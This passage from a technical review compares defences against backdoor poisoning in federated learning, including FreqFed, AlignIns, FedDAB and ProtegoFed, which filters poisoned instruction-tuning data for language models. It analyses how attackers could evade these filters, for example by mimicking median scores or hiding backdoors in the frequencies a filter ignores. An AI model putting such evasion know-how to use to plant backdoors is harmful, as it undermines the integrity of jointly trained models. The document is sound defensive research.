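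Another experiment shows that the clustering may contribute little to this success. The attackers, 80 of 200 clients, each poisoned a random 5% to 20% of their data, which filled the gap between poisoned and honest models. The clustering rejected only honest clients, and two thirds of those it kept were malicious. Used alone, the clustering left the backdoor working 100% of the time. The complete method filtered hardly any better, but it still reduced the backdoor's success rate to 0% because updates this close to honest ones carried a weak backdoor that the noise could erase. FLAME needs an honest majority, and it failed once more than half the clients were malicious.

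All methods that compare clients need their individual updates, which secure aggregation hides. *FLAME* offers a version in which two servers each hold half of the information and compute the result jointly. This protects the clients as long as the servers do not collude.

*Multi-metrics adaptively identifies backdoors in Federated learning* (2023) introduced Multi-Metrics, a defense that measures each update by Manhattan distance (the sum of the absolute changes in all weights), ordinary (Euclidean) distance and cosine similarity. For each measure, the server adds up the differences between a client's value and every other client's. It then rescales the client's three totals to account for their spread and correlation, combines them into one score, and averages only the updates with the lowest scores. In the paper's CIFAR-10 test of an attack that limits its distance from the global model,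 the attack succeeded 18% to 30% of the time when the server used a single measure and 0.56% of the time when it used all three.

### How an honest client gets flagged

Suppose five clients train a model with three weights. Clients A, B and C have similar data, while D is honest but has unusual data. Client E uses the third weight for a backdoor and doubles its update. The table gives each client's Krum score, assuming one attacker, and the average cosine similarity between its update and the other four.

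| Client | Update | Krum score | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, honest | (4, 2, 0) | 2 | 0.88 |
| B, honest | (4, 1, 0) | 3 | 0.82 |
| C, honest | (3, 2, 0) | 3 | 0.89 |
| D, honest but unusual | (1, 4, 0) | 21 | 0.61 |
| E, malicious | (8, 4, 4) | 77 | 0.83 |

The Krum score correctly singles out E. The average cosine singles out D instead and makes E look like the most typical client, because E has the median value.

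Now suppose E sends (4, 2, 2) without doubling it. The cosines stay the same, but E's Krum score falls to 9, and D has the worst value on both measures. If the server drops D, which is honest, and averages the other four updates, the attack gets stronger. The backdoor weight moves by 2/4, or 0.5, compared with 2/5, or 0.4, without any defence. FoolsGold would instead give D the most weight and flag A and C as suspicious, because their updates have a cosine similarity of 0.99.

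### AlignIns

Xu, Zhang and Hu (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning via Direction Alignment Inspection*, argue that differences in honest clients' data easily distort comparisons between pairs of clients, and that a single cosine similarity over millions of weights hides small but important changes. Their defence, AlignIns, gives each update two scores.

The direction score is the cosine similarity between the update and the current global model's weights $\theta$:

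$$\omega_i = \frac{\Delta_i \cdot \theta}{\lVert\Delta_i\rVert\,\lVert\theta\rVert}$$

This comparison is unusual because $\theta$ is the whole model, not its latest change. A clearly positive score means the client is making the model's weights larger overall, and a clearly negative score usually means it is shrinking them. Neither is suspicious in itself. Xu and colleagues assume that malicious clients, which train on two tasks at once, score differently from honest ones.

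The sign score depends on whether a client moves individual weights up or down. For each weight, the server takes a vote among all clients on the direction of the change, and the results form a list of signs $p$. It then looks only at the client's $k$ largest changes, which are 30% of the weights by default, and calculates the share that agree with the vote:

$$\rho_i = 1 - \frac{\#\{\text{large changes whose sign differs from } p\}}{k}$$

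If 800 of a client's 1,000 largest changes match the majority sign, its score is 0.8. The score excludes small changes because their signs are mostly noise.

The server then converts each score into a distance from the median, measured in standard deviations:

$$z_i = \frac{x_i - \text{median}(x)}{\text{standard deviation}(x)}$$

The defense rejects a client if either distance exceeds 1 in either direction, so it can reject a client for agreeing too closely with the others. It then clips the remaining updates to their median length and averages them.

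The threshold of 1 is strict. If honest scores followed a bell curve, about a third of honest clients would fail each check even without an attack. In the team's tests without an attack, the defence reduced accuracy by 0.8 points on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 when clients had similar data. When clients had dissimilar data, it reduced accuracy by 1.3 points on CIFAR-10 and 4.2 on CIFAR-100. Accuracy probably fell because the defence discarded useful honest updates.

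In their main experiments, Xu and colleagues simulated 20 clients, 4 of them malicious, who all took part in every round. The trigger was a small plus sign. For tests with dissimilar data, they divided the images among clients using a Dirichlet parameter of 0.5. They used the plain *BadNets* attack, the distributed backdoor attack (DBA), which gives each malicious client one piece of a split trigger, and Neurotoxin, which confines the backdoor to weights that other clients have barely changed. They also simulated a perfect filter that removes all malicious updates and no others. The table gives attack success rates on CIFAR-10 with dissimilar data when malicious clients poisoned half their images, and clean accuracy without an attack.

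| Defence | BadNets | DBA | Neurotoxin | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 71.6% | 76.6% | 85.1% |
| Multi-Krum | 95.6% | 53.8% | 1.2% | 70.9% |
| FoolsGold | 83.3% | 63.6% | 1.5% | 86.0% |
| Multi-Metrics | 95.7% | 43.7% | 98.9% | 82.0% |
| AlignIns | 1.7% | 1.1% | 2.1% | 83.8% |
| Perfect filter | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.8% | 85.1% |

A model without a backdoor also shows a 1.8% attack success rate through ordinary mistakes, so AlignIns left no measurable backdoor here. On CIFAR-100, the average attack success rate was 0.64% with AlignIns, 0.59% with the perfect filter and 98.7% without a defence. With AlignIns, the rate also stayed low when the server picked 20 of 100 clients per round (1.9% on dissimilar data) and on Tiny-ImageNet, a larger image collection (0.4% or less). F3BA, an attack that optimises its trigger, had a success rate between 2.0% and 5.2% against AlignIns,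 depending on how the data were distributed.

Several older defences did worse than no defence. Multi-Krum and Multi-Metrics both raised the success rate of *BadNets*, probably because they threw out honest updates and kept malicious ones, as in the five-client example.

Xu and colleagues also tested the parts of AlignIns separately against *BadNets*. When clients had similar data, either check alone kept the attack's success rate below 4%. When their data was dissimilar, the success rate was 94% with the sign check alone, 78% with the direction check alone, and 47% with both. Adding the clipping step, which caps the length of updates, reduced it to 1.7%. This is surprising because Xu and colleagues argue that length is a poor guide to backdoors.

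The defense's performance also depended on its thresholds. On CIFAR-10, doubling both to 2 raised the attack success rate to 57% for *BadNets* and 81% for PGD, an attack that keeps the malicious model within a set distance of the global model. Tightening only the direction threshold to 0.5 also raised PGD's success rate, from 2.3% to 64%. On CIFAR-100, the defense worked well at every setting tested. A real server has no triggered test images for tuning the thresholds, so it could not tell whether they were in a good range.

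AlignIns has a proof that its result stays within a bounded distance of the honest average. The proof holds only if fewer than a third of the clients are malicious and the thresholds are loose enough to keep most honest clients.

### Making honest clients more alike

If honest updates differ too much to compare, a defence can change how honest clients train. *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks via Alignment Checking in Model-Contrastive Federated Learning* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) does this with FedDAB, whose server-side checks closely follow those of AlignIns.

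Before a network classifies an image, it turns the image into a list of numbers called a representation. Let $z$ be the representation from the client's current model, $z_g$ the one from the global model, and $z_{\text{old}}$ the one from the client's previous model. FedDAB adds this penalty to the client's training objective:

$$-\log \frac{e^{\cos(z,\,z_g)}}{e^{\cos(z,\,z_g)} + e^{\cos(z,\,z_{\text{old}})}}$$

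The penalty is small when the current representation points in the same direction as the global model's and in a different direction from the client's old one. A similar term uses distances instead of angles. Together, the two terms discourage honest clients from drifting towards their own data, which should make malicious clients easier to spot. An attacker could add the same penalty to its own training to blend in, but none of the paper's four attacks does this.

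To check direction, the server computes each update's average cosine similarity to the others, as in the five-client example. To check signs, it uses the AlignIns method but also counts signs from the previous three rounds. The server must therefore recognise returning clients and store their histories, which took 1.2 gigabytes for 20 clients and 5.9 gigabytes for 100. Xu and colleagues instead assume that clients send their updates anonymously. In a network of millions of phones, a given phone might take part only once and so have no history to use.

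Zhang's team compared defences as the share of malicious clients rose, again with 20 clients and a plus-shaped trigger. The data were somewhat more evenly spread, with a Dirichlet parameter of 1. These are the success rates of *BadNets* on CIFAR-10:

| Defence | 30% malicious | 40% malicious | 50% malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.96% | 99.94% | 100% |
| Multi-Krum | 99.8% | 99.98% | 100% |
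| Multi-Metrics | 93.7% | 93.5% | 99.6% |
| FoolsGold | 3.7% | 4.0% | 5.8% |
| AlignIns | 2.9% | 3.2% | 5.7% |
| FedDAB | 3.2% | 3.0% | 3.0% |

FedDAB outperforms AlignIns only at higher shares of malicious clients, and the gap is small. The gap looks larger on CIFAR-100, where the attack success rate averaged 9.7% for AlignIns across all attacks and shares but stayed below 1% for FedDAB. Almost all of that difference comes from *BadNets* with half the clients malicious, where the attack succeeded 100% of the time against AlignIns. Without that case, AlignIns would have averaged 1.5%. A sudden collapse would be expected when exactly half the clients are malicious, because a median no longer reliably comes from the honest clients.

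The results beyond that point are harder to understand. With 70% of clients malicious, Zhang and colleagues report an average attack success rate of about 14% for both Neurotoxin and PGD. FedDAB's filter keeps the clients closest to the median, and these should usually be the attackers when most clients are malicious. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the medians shift towards the malicious clients, but that shift should make the attacks much more successful than they report.

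When the researchers removed parts of the defence, the changes to training mattered less than the choice of which weights to check. On CIFAR-100 with 30% of clients malicious, applying both checks to all weights left an average attack success rate of 4.1%. Adding the training penalty reduced this to 1.5%, while restricting the sign check to the largest half of the weight changes reduced it to 1.2% without the penalty and 0.8% with it.

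### What a defender's own simulation can show

The most reliable comparisons in these papers are between versions of the same defence, because the attack, data and code stay the same. In one such comparison, researchers found that AlignIns needs its clipping step. Comparisons with other teams' defences are less reliable, because the researchers run a competitor's method in a setting it may not suit and have little reason to tune it carefully.

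FoolsGold's results show how much this can matter. In the experiments of Xu and colleagues, *BadNets* succeeded against it 83% of the time with 20% of clients malicious. Zhang and colleagues used the same type of network, dataset and number of clients, but measured a success rate of only 3.7% with 30% malicious. Zhang's team spread the data more evenly, but that probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because Xu's team measured 69% even with evenly spread data. The learning rates and the number of rounds also differed, and Zhang's team recorded the success rate in the round with the best clean accuracy. Results for Multi-Metrics also differ widely. Its inventors report a 0.56% success rate for PGD on CIFAR-10, while Zhang's team measured 92% in its own setting.

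AlignIns fared better. Zhang's team, which had no stake in the method, found attack success rates of about 3% on CIFAR-10 with 30% of clients malicious. This is useful confirmation, but the two teams' experiments were so similar, down to the shape of the trigger, that it is weak evidence about other conditions.

A long list of attacks can also be less varied than it looks. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, Zhang and colleagues report the same success rates for PGD and *BadNets* against an undefended model, to two decimal places, at all three shares of malicious clients. PGD is supposed to limit how far the malicious model moves from the global one, but they set the limit to the length of the entire global model. The limit probably never took effect, which would mean that they counted the same attack twice. Xu's and Zhang's teams also describe Neurotoxin differently. Xu's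 version confines the backdoor to the 75% of weights that changed least in the previous round, while Zhang's confines it to the 75% with the largest values in the previous global model.

Differences of a point or two between defences mean little. For Neurotoxin on CIFAR-100 with half the clients malicious, Zhang and colleagues report an attack success rate against FedDAB of 0.43% in one comparison and 4.61% in another, with apparently the same settings. A high success rate also doesn't always mean that the defence failed. On Sentiment140, a collection of tweets labelled positive or negative, the rate against FedDAB was 40%, but Xu and colleagues found that even a perfect filter left 42% with the same trigger sentence, because the model often misclassifies tweets even when it has no backdoor.

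The larger problem is that the defenders choose the attacks. In the main experiments on AlignIns, the attackers do not know which defence the server uses. Xu and colleagues also tested two attacks by clients who do know. In one, each malicious client copies the signs of a randomly chosen honest update, and in the other it copies the majority's signs everywhere. Both failed, with success rates below 2.5%. AlignIns also rejects clients that agree too closely with the majority, so it caught those that copied the majority's signs and got a perfect sign score of 1.0. An attacker who understood this would aim for the median score, which would have been a harder test.

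## Defenders' experiments that transform updates into frequencies

Some researchers transform clients' weights into frequencies before comparing them, hoping that a backdoor changes certain frequencies more than ordinary differences between clients do. The best-known defence of this kind is FreqFed, which Fereidooni and colleagues designed to work regardless of the type of attack and how the clients' data are distributed.

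### FreqFed step by step

FreqFed's server does the following in each round:

1. It collects the trained models $W_1, \dots, W_K$ from the $K$ clients. These are complete sets of weights, not updates.
2. It arranges each model's weights in a square grid with $N$ rows and $N$ columns and applies the DCT along the rows and columns. Each position $(i, j)$ in the new grid holds the coefficient for one combination of a vertical and a horizontal frequency, starting from zero.
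3. It keeps only the coefficients with $i + j \le N/2$, which are the low frequencies, and puts them in a list $F_k$ for each client.
4. It computes the cosine distance $1 - \cos(F_k, F_l)$ between every pair of clients.
5. It runs the clustering algorithm HDBSCAN on these distances and accepts the clients in the largest cluster.
6. It averages the accepted clients' complete models, giving each the same weight.

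The server uses the frequencies only to choose which clients to accept. In the last step, it averages those clients' original weights, including the information it ignored during selection.

Using complete models instead of updates changes what the cosine measures. All clients start the round from the same global model $\theta$, so their models still point in nearly the same direction after training. For small updates, the distance between clients $a$ and $b$ is approximately

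$$1-\cos(\theta+\Delta_a,\ \theta+\Delta_b)\;\approx\;\frac{\lVert \Delta_a^{\perp}-\Delta_b^{\perp}\rVert^2}{2\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2}$$

where $\Delta^{\perp}$ is the part of an update at right angles to $\theta$. For example, if the global model is (100, 0, 0) and two clients send updates of (0, 3, 0) and (0, 0, 3), the distance is 0.0009. If the second client multiplies its update by ten, the distance grows to about 0.043. A cosine between the updates themselves would not change at all. FreqFed can therefore notice an attacker who scales up an update, even though the cosine ignores length. The same approximation applies when the server uses only the low-frequency part of each model.

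### Why the transform alone changes nothing

The DCT amounts to multiplying a list of numbers by a matrix $C$, each row of which is one cosine wave. With the usual constants, every row has length 1 and is at right angles to all the others, so $C^{\top}C$ is the identity matrix. For any two lists $a$ and $b$,

$$(Ca)\cdot(Cb) = a^{\top}C^{\top}C\,b = a\cdot b$$

Setting $b = a$ shows that the transform also preserves lengths, so it preserves cosine similarity, which depends only on dot products and lengths. The two-dimensional transform applies the same operation to the columns and then to the rows, so it preserves cosine similarity too. A server that kept every coefficient would therefore compute the same distances and find the same clusters as one that never transformed the weights. Any advantage of FreqFed must come from discarding coefficients in the third step.

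It discards most of them. The condition $i + j \le N/2$ selects a triangle in one corner of the grid, with two sides of length $N/2$. Its area is $\tfrac12 (N/2)^2 = N^2/8$, an eighth of the grid. The exact count, for even $N$, is slightly higher:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{N/2}\left(\tfrac{N}{2}-i+1\right)=\frac{N^2}{8}+\frac{3N}{4}+1$$

This is 15 of 64 coefficients in an 8-by-8 grid but only 12.6% of a 512-by-512 grid.

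Discarding coefficients can help or hurt detection. Suppose each client's update has four coefficients and the server keeps the first two. Two honest clients have (2, 0, 2, 0) and (2, 0, −2, 0), so they differ only at a high frequency. One attacker puts its backdoor at a low frequency and has (2, 2, 0, 0), while another uses a high frequency and has (2, 0, 0, 2).

| Pair of clients | Cosine, all four coefficients | Cosine, first two only |
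|---|---|---|
| The two honest clients | 0 | 1 |
| Honest client and low-frequency attacker | 0.5 | 0.71 |
| Honest client and high-frequency attacker | 0.5 | 1 |

With all four coefficients, both attackers look more like the honest clients than the honest clients look like each other. Keeping only the first two coefficients brings the honest clients together and separates the low-frequency attacker, but makes the high-frequency attacker indistinguishable from an honest client.

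Huang and Yang (2026) argue in *TASER* that FreqFed brings no significant improvement over FLAME, which clusters untransformed models, because the DCT preserves the distances and angles between models. This argument is incomplete because it applies to the full transform, and FreqFed keeps only an eighth of the coefficients. Whether that eighth is a better basis for comparison depends on which frequencies contain the backdoor and which contain the differences among honest clients' models.

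The formula printed in the FreqFed paper also uses constants that differ from the usual ones and do not preserve angles. They make the coefficients with zero frequency in either direction very small compared with the rest, so these coefficients would barely affect the distances. This may be a misprint, since standard software offers the usual constants.

### Why a backdoor might appear at low frequencies

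Fereidooni and colleagues look at low frequencies because earlier research had found that most of the energy in a network's weights is there, and that networks learn low frequencies before high ones. They then hypothesise, though neither finding implies it, that a backdoor shifts energy among the low-frequency coefficients.

The first observation is about where the weights are large, but a defender needs to know where they differ between clients. Suppose the global model has a low-frequency coefficient of 100 and a high-frequency coefficient of 10, and a malicious client raises the high-frequency one to 13. About 98% of that client's model energy is at the low frequency, but the malicious change is all at the high frequency. All clients inherit the large low-frequency coefficients from the server, so a defender can learn little from them about what any particular client did.

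The second observation, called spectral bias, is about a different kind of frequency, which is how quickly a network's output changes as its input changes. If the correct output is the sum of a slow wave and a fast wave, a network usually learns the slow wave first.

Backdoors seem to be simple in this sense. *Acquiring Clean Language Models from Backdoor Poisoned Datasets by Downscaling Frequency Space* (2024) measured the frequencies of the relationship between inputs and outputs while BERT, a language model, trained on a poisoned set of film reviews. The backdoor relationship was more strongly biased towards low frequencies than the ordinary one, and the model learned it significantly faster. This makes sense because every review with the trigger has the same label, however much the reviews otherwise differ.

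However, a relationship that varies slowly with the input does not necessarily change the weights in a slowly varying pattern. Reordering a network's hidden neurons changes the DCT of its weights but not its outputs, so the same backdoor can have different weight frequencies in two networks that behave identically.

### Frequencies without a natural order

Some weights do have a meaningful order. An image network's filters are small grids of weights that slide across a picture, and neighbouring weights act on neighbouring pixels. But these grids are often only three weights wide, while a layer can have hundreds of neurons in an arbitrary order. Layers also have different shapes, and the published FreqFed algorithm does not specify how to fit them into a square grid, so two programmers could follow it and get different low frequencies for the same model.

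The server can still compare clients because their models list their weights in the same order. But if that order carries no information, the low frequencies are an arbitrary sample of the differences between clients. In FreqFed's CIFAR-10 network, which has about 2.7 million weights, the sample would contain about 340,000 coefficients. If updates are spread evenly over the frequencies, a cosine similarity computed from a sample that large would usually be within a few thousandths of the similarity over all the weights. FreqFed would then work about as well as clustering the complete models, possibly quite well, but its success would not depend on frequency.

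The server could test whether low frequencies matter by shuffling the rows and columns of every client's weights in the same random way before applying the DCT. This would destroy any natural order while preserving the differences between clients. If FreqFed still detected the attackers equally well, low frequencies would have no special role. The FreqFed paper reports neither this test nor one that keeps a random eighth of the weights without any transform.

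The word "frequency" has also caused a misunderstanding. *XFED* (2026), an attack paper, describes FreqFed as counting how often each client modifies individual parameters over many rounds. FreqFed does not count these changes, and it examines each round separately.

### FreqFed's results

Fereidooni and colleagues tested FreqFed on nine datasets, including images, Reddit posts, speech and network traffic. In the main CIFAR-10 experiments, 30% of clients were malicious, and each of these poisoned half of its data. The table gives attack success rates.

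| Attack | Unattacked model | No defence | FreqFed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel pattern | 0.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| Natural feature of the image | 0.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| Split trigger (DBA) | 0.4% | 93.8% | 0.4% |
| Unusual images, with a limit on model distance | 4.2% | 73.4% | 4.1% |
| 3DFed | 9.9% | 94.6% | 10.4% |

3DFed is an attack that adapts to the server's responses and uses decoy models to confuse the server's filter. The measured attack success rate stays near 10% even without an attack, because the test includes pictures that actually belong to the target class. In every row, the defended model has about the same attack success rate as a model that was never attacked, and its clean accuracy is within 0.3 percentage points of that model's.

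Clients had fairly similar data in these experiments, with 90% of each client's images drawn from all classes. In a separate experiment, the researchers reduced this share as far as zero, at which point each client had images of only one class. FreqFed still kept the success rate of the constrain-and-scale attack at 0%.

FreqFed also blocked attacks on other kinds of data. In a test on network traffic from household devices, an attacker tried to make the model overlook packets from Mirai, a botnet of hijacked devices. The model missed 98.5% of those packets without a defence and none with FreqFed. In 15 tests of networks that classify molecules and other graphs, attacks succeeded 65% to 100% of the time without a defence and 0% with FreqFed, even though 49% of the clients were malicious. FreqFed depends on honest clients forming the largest cluster, so it can fail once half or more of the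 clients are malicious.

Two experiments used triggers with unusual frequencies. One was a speech trigger that Fereidooni's team describes as hidden in low audio frequencies, which the team suggests makes the malicious model stand out at low weight frequencies. The other was FTrojan, which changes middle and high frequencies in the image, but FreqFed also reduced its success on CIFAR-10 from as much as 98.3% to 0%. Detection apparently did not depend on which frequencies the trigger used.

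These results show that FreqFed detects many attacks, but they don't show that frequencies are the reason. In a comparison of defences against the constrain-and-scale attack, with 25% of clients malicious, FLAME, FoolsGold and an earlier defence called DeepSight also reduced the attack's success rate to 0% on all three datasets. The defences differed only in clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, where the unattacked model scored 86.6%, FreqFed scored 86.5%, FLAME 85.6%, DeepSight 83.9% and FoolsGold 77.6%. Unlike FreqFed, FLAME adds noise to the model, which could easily explain the 0.9-point difference between them.

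The result for FoolsGold is also hard to reconcile with earlier work. Constrain-and-scale succeeded against FoolsGold 100% of the time on both CIFAR-10 and device traffic in the *FLAME* experiments, but 0% of the time on both in the FreqFed experiments, although the two papers share several authors. The difference suggests that these comparisons depend heavily on settings.

FreqFed had a much larger advantage against attacks meant to ruin the model's accuracy instead of planting a backdoor. With 49% of clients malicious, accuracy on handwritten digits under the strongest such attack was 98.3% with FreqFed and 70.9% with the next best defence. This suggests that FreqFed's filter helps even when many clients are malicious. But these attacks use updates built to cause general damage, so the result is only weak evidence that the filter would catch a backdoor hidden within ordinary variation.

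### Attackers who know about FreqFed

The team also simulated attackers who knew how FreqFed works. In the first test, the attacker trained its model to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{ano}}$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}}$ measures errors on the ordinary and backdoor examples, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{ano}}$ is the cosine distance between the low frequencies of the attacker's model and those of an honest model. A smaller $\alpha$ puts more emphasis on evading detection. The attacker either knew the honest clients' models or trained a substitute on its own clean data. Without a defence, the attack succeeded between 93.8% and 100% of the time on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10. FreqFed reduced its success to 0% in all the reported CIFAR-10 and MNIST tests.

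These figures are all for $\alpha = 0.7$, which gives evasion a weight of only 0.3. Its effect may have been even smaller than that weight suggests, because cosine distances between complete models are so small. If two updates are each 5% as long as the global model and at right angles to it and to each other, the distance between the resulting models is about 0.0025. Weighted by 0.3, this distance adds less than 0.001 to the total loss, while the classification error is typically hundreds of times larger. Training would then do little to match the honest frequencies. An attacker would normally try many values of $\alpha$, including ones close to zero, and choose the one that evades the filter while preserving the backdoor.

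In a more demanding test, Fereidooni and colleagues ran FreqFed against a published attack that adjusts its own constraints automatically. They report that FreqFed reduced the attack's success to 0% with 10% to 49% of clients malicious, whether or not the attacker knew the defence. This partly addresses the concern about a fixed $\alpha$. However, they summarise the experiment in a paragraph and do not describe the constraints the attacker used, so it is hard to tell how closely the malicious models' low frequencies matched those of honest models.

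Another attacker tried to place the backdoor entirely in the frequencies that FreqFed ignores. After every pass over its data, it transformed its model's weights into frequencies, replaced the low-frequency coefficients with those of a clean model, transformed the result back into weights, and continued training. The backdoor's success rate was 0% both with FreqFed and without any defence.

The attack therefore failed before FreqFed had anything to detect. Fereidooni's team concludes that an attacker cannot insert a backdoor without changing the low frequencies, but the attack may have failed because of the method they used. Overwriting an eighth of the coefficients after each pass disrupts whatever the network has just learned. On MNIST, it also damaged the ordinary task, reducing clean accuracy from 96.8% to 83.9%. A gentler attack would remove the low-frequency part of every training step,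 keeping those coefficients fixed while the rest of the network adapted around them.

FreqFed would have no defence against a successful version of this attack. If a malicious model has exactly the same low-frequency coefficients as an honest one, the cosine distance between them is zero, and the filter must treat them alike. In the CIFAR-10 network, the attacker could still change more than 2.3 million other coefficients. The researchers say the inverse transform is approximate and would leave detectable differences at low frequencies, but the DCT is exactly invertible apart from tiny rounding errors. Any significant differences in their experiment therefore probably came from further training or inconsistent scaling.

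They also tested an attacker who exploits the clustering by having all malicious clients send nearly the same model, hoping to form the largest cluster if the honest clients split into several. Each honest client held images of only one class, which should make a split more likely. Without a defence, the attack's success rate rose from 60.6% with 10% of clients malicious to 100% with 30% or more. With FreqFed, it was 0% at every share up to 49%. This result is stronger than the replacement test's because the attack worked when the server had no defence.

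### Evidence for middle frequencies

Huang and Yang compared 50 honest and 50 malicious clients over 400 rounds, recording which DCT coefficients of each client's gradients were largest. For an older attack that doesn't try to imitate honest training, the differences between the two groups were scattered. For PFedBA, which chooses a trigger whose gradients resemble those of the ordinary task, malicious clients more often had large coefficients in a band of middle frequencies.

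They argue that a stealthy attacker has to imitate honest clients at low frequencies and avoid suspicious noise at high ones, which leaves only the middle frequencies for the backdoor. This is plausible for an attacker who faces a frequency-based filter, but PFedBA aligns gradients as a whole, which gives no reason to expect it to treat the middle frequencies differently. The position of the band also depends on the order of the weights. The finding is still evidence against the assumption that backdoors show up mainly at low frequencies.

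They use this finding in a defence called TASER, designed for swarms of drones that exchange updates with their neighbours instead of a central server. Each drone transforms the gradients from several batches of its own data and gives each frequency the score

$$\text{score}_k = \sum_b \hat g_{b,k}^{\,2} + \Big|\sum_b \hat g_{b,k}\Big|$$

where $\hat g_{b,k}$ is coefficient $k$ for batch $b$. A coefficient of 1 in two batches scores 4, while one that is 1 in the first batch and −1 in the second scores 2, so the score favours frequencies on which the batches agree. The drone keeps the highest-scoring frequencies, requests only those from its neighbours, and converts the combined coefficients back into weights.

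TASER removes frequencies instead of clients, so it doesn't have to decide who is malicious. Huang and Yang report attack success rates below 20% and an accuracy loss of less than 5% against attacks that evade outlier filters. This is a more modest claim than the 0% attack success rate reported for FreqFed. But each drone tells its neighbours which frequencies it will keep, so a malicious neighbour could put its backdoor in those frequencies.

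### Fourier transforms across clients

A server can also apply a transform to the values that different clients propose for the same weight. *FedRDF* (Mármol Campos, Gonzalez-Vidal and colleagues, 2024) introduced a way to do this with the Fourier transform. For each weight, the server collects one value from every client, sorts the values, and uses the transform to estimate where they are most densely packed. It then takes a value from that region as the new weight. "Frequency" here means how common a value is among clients and is unrelated to how the weights are arranged in the model.

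If 60 clients propose values near 0.1 and 40 attackers propose values near 5, the average is about 2.06, but the values are probably densest near 0.1. The printed formula, however, applies the transform directly to the sorted values and picks the value at the position of the largest coefficient. When all values are positive, no coefficient can exceed the first, which is their sum, so the formula would select the smallest value regardless of where the values are densest. The software is presumably closer to the description in words.

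The researchers tested the Fourier method on handwriting from 100 people. Without an attack, it reached 85.3% accuracy, compared with 87.0% for ordinary averaging. They then had malicious clients coordinate their updates to do as much damage as possible while staying close enough together to look normal. When 45% of clients were malicious, accuracy was 80.8% with the Fourier method and 5.6% when the server took the median value for each weight. At 50%, accuracy with the Fourier method fell to 6.0%.

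Ordinary averaging is more accurate when all clients are honest, so FedRDF first checks whether it needs the Fourier method. It repeatedly uses a statistical test to compare a sample of clients' values with the rest, and switches methods only if enough comparisons show a difference. A backdoor attacker who kept their values within the normal range might not trigger the switch.

*FLAegis* (Mármol Campos, González-Vidal and colleagues, 2025) added a filter before the Fourier step. The server divides the range of weight values into 45 equal bands and replaces each weight with a symbol for its band. It uses these symbols to compute cosine similarities between clients, then groups the clients by similarity. If it finds more than one group, it divides the clients into two and rejects the smaller group. The Fourier method then combines the remaining models.

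In tests with 50 clients, this filter classified every client correctly under three of the six attacks whenever at least 10% of clients were malicious. But when no clients were malicious, it wrongly rejected about a fifth of them. It was also less reliable when attackers all copied the update of one unusual honest client. With 40% of clients malicious, accuracy under that attack was 81.5% with the complete defence and 59.2% when ordinary averaging replaced the Fourier step. Ordinary averaging was slightly more accurate against the other five attacks with the same percentage of malicious clients, so the Fourier step helped mainly when the filter failed.

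Neither project tested a backdoor. The researchers focused on attacks that reduce overall accuracy, partly because they consider these harder to detect. Their accuracy figures don't measure whether the methods would stop a backdoor, since a successful backdoor barely changes accuracy on clean data. A small change that stays within the range of honest clients' updates could well get past both methods.

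### Gradients of single training examples

*ProtegoFed* moves the inspection to the clients, which can see their own data. In its setting, organisations jointly instruction-tune a language model, training it on example questions and answers. The clients are honest, but some of the examples they collected from users or other sources contain backdoors. Defences such as FreqFed are unsuitable on their own here because every client's update may carry the backdoor, leaving no clean majority to identify.

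The clients leave the language model's original weights unchanged and train small additional matrices instead, a common technique called LoRA. Before training begins, they filter their data in three stages:

1. Each client computes a separate gradient for every example, using 16,384 weights from the last layer. It applies the DCT and uses UMAP, an algorithm that places similar items close together, to map the results onto a plane. It then looks for clusters and sends the server the average coefficients of the largest one.
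2. The server clusters these averages, takes the largest cluster, and returns its average to every client. This is meant to exclude clients whose data are mostly poisoned.
3. Each client adds the server's average to its own examples, clusters them again, and trains only on the cluster that contains it.

Unlike FreqFed, ProtegoFed keeps every coefficient, and its DCT is scaled to preserve lengths and angles, so the distances between examples don't change. Transforming an average also gives the same result as averaging the transforms. Since UMAP and the clustering algorithms work from distances, the defence should find the same clusters without the DCT, apart from rounding errors and UMAP's randomness. The experiments include no version without the transform, so their good results are evidence that the gradients of single examples can expose poisoned data, but not evidence that converting those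 gradients to frequencies helps.

Those results cover four sets of questions and four kinds of trigger: inserted words, an inserted sentence, a combination of words in different parts of the prompt, and a biblical writing style. Each of the 25 clients had 10% of its examples poisoned. Without a defence, attacks succeeded between 21% and 99.9% of the time. ProtegoFed identified 92% to 100% of the poisoned examples and reduced the success rate to 0% in all 16 pairings of question set and trigger. It also removed some clean examples, which made up about a quarter of the removals in the worst case. When no data were poisoned, the defence lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. The filtering took about 13 seconds, roughly 1% of the training time.

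Exchanging information with the server greatly improved ProtegoFed's detection of poisoned examples. *Gracefully Filtering Backdoor Samples for Generative Large Language Models without Retraining* (2024) describes GraCeFul, the method ProtegoFed builds on, which also separates examples by their transformed gradients but was designed for centralised training. When each of ten clients ran GraCeFul on its own data, it found only 47% to 79% of the poisoned examples, and attacks still succeeded 22% to 92% of the time. A single client had too few examples to form clear clusters. In ProtegoFed's hardest test, where poisoned data dominated some clients, clients found only about half of the poisoned examples without the server's average and nearly all of them with it.

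The choice of weights also made a large difference. LoRA adds two matrices to each chosen layer, and one of them starts as all zeros. In one test, ProtegoFed found every poisoned example using the gradients of that matrix in the last layer. Using the gradients of the other matrix, it found 37%, and only about 8% of the examples it flagged were poisoned, no better than random selection. This is expected because the other matrix has no effect on the output while the first is all zeros, so its gradients are zero at the start of training.

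ProtegoFed relies on clients to filter their own data, which a malicious client would not do. Its developers therefore tested it together with FreqFed when 40% of clients deliberately trained on poisoned data. The attack success rate was 40.3% with ProtegoFed alone, about 98% with FreqFed alone, and 0% with both. FreqFed evidently removed the malicious clients once the honest ones had cleaned their data. This gives FreqFed some support from a different research team, although the malicious clients did not try to disguise their updates.

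The ProtegoFed paper also argues that evading its filter would weaken the backdoor. An effective backdoor gives the same output for every input with the trigger, so the relationship between input and output is simple and quick to learn. To make the backdoor resemble clean data, an attacker would have to complicate that relationship, and the model would then learn it less well. In a test that assigned four different outputs to the same trigger, ProtegoFed's detection rate fell to 62%, so the disguise partly worked, but the attack succeeded only 0.75% of the time even without the defence.

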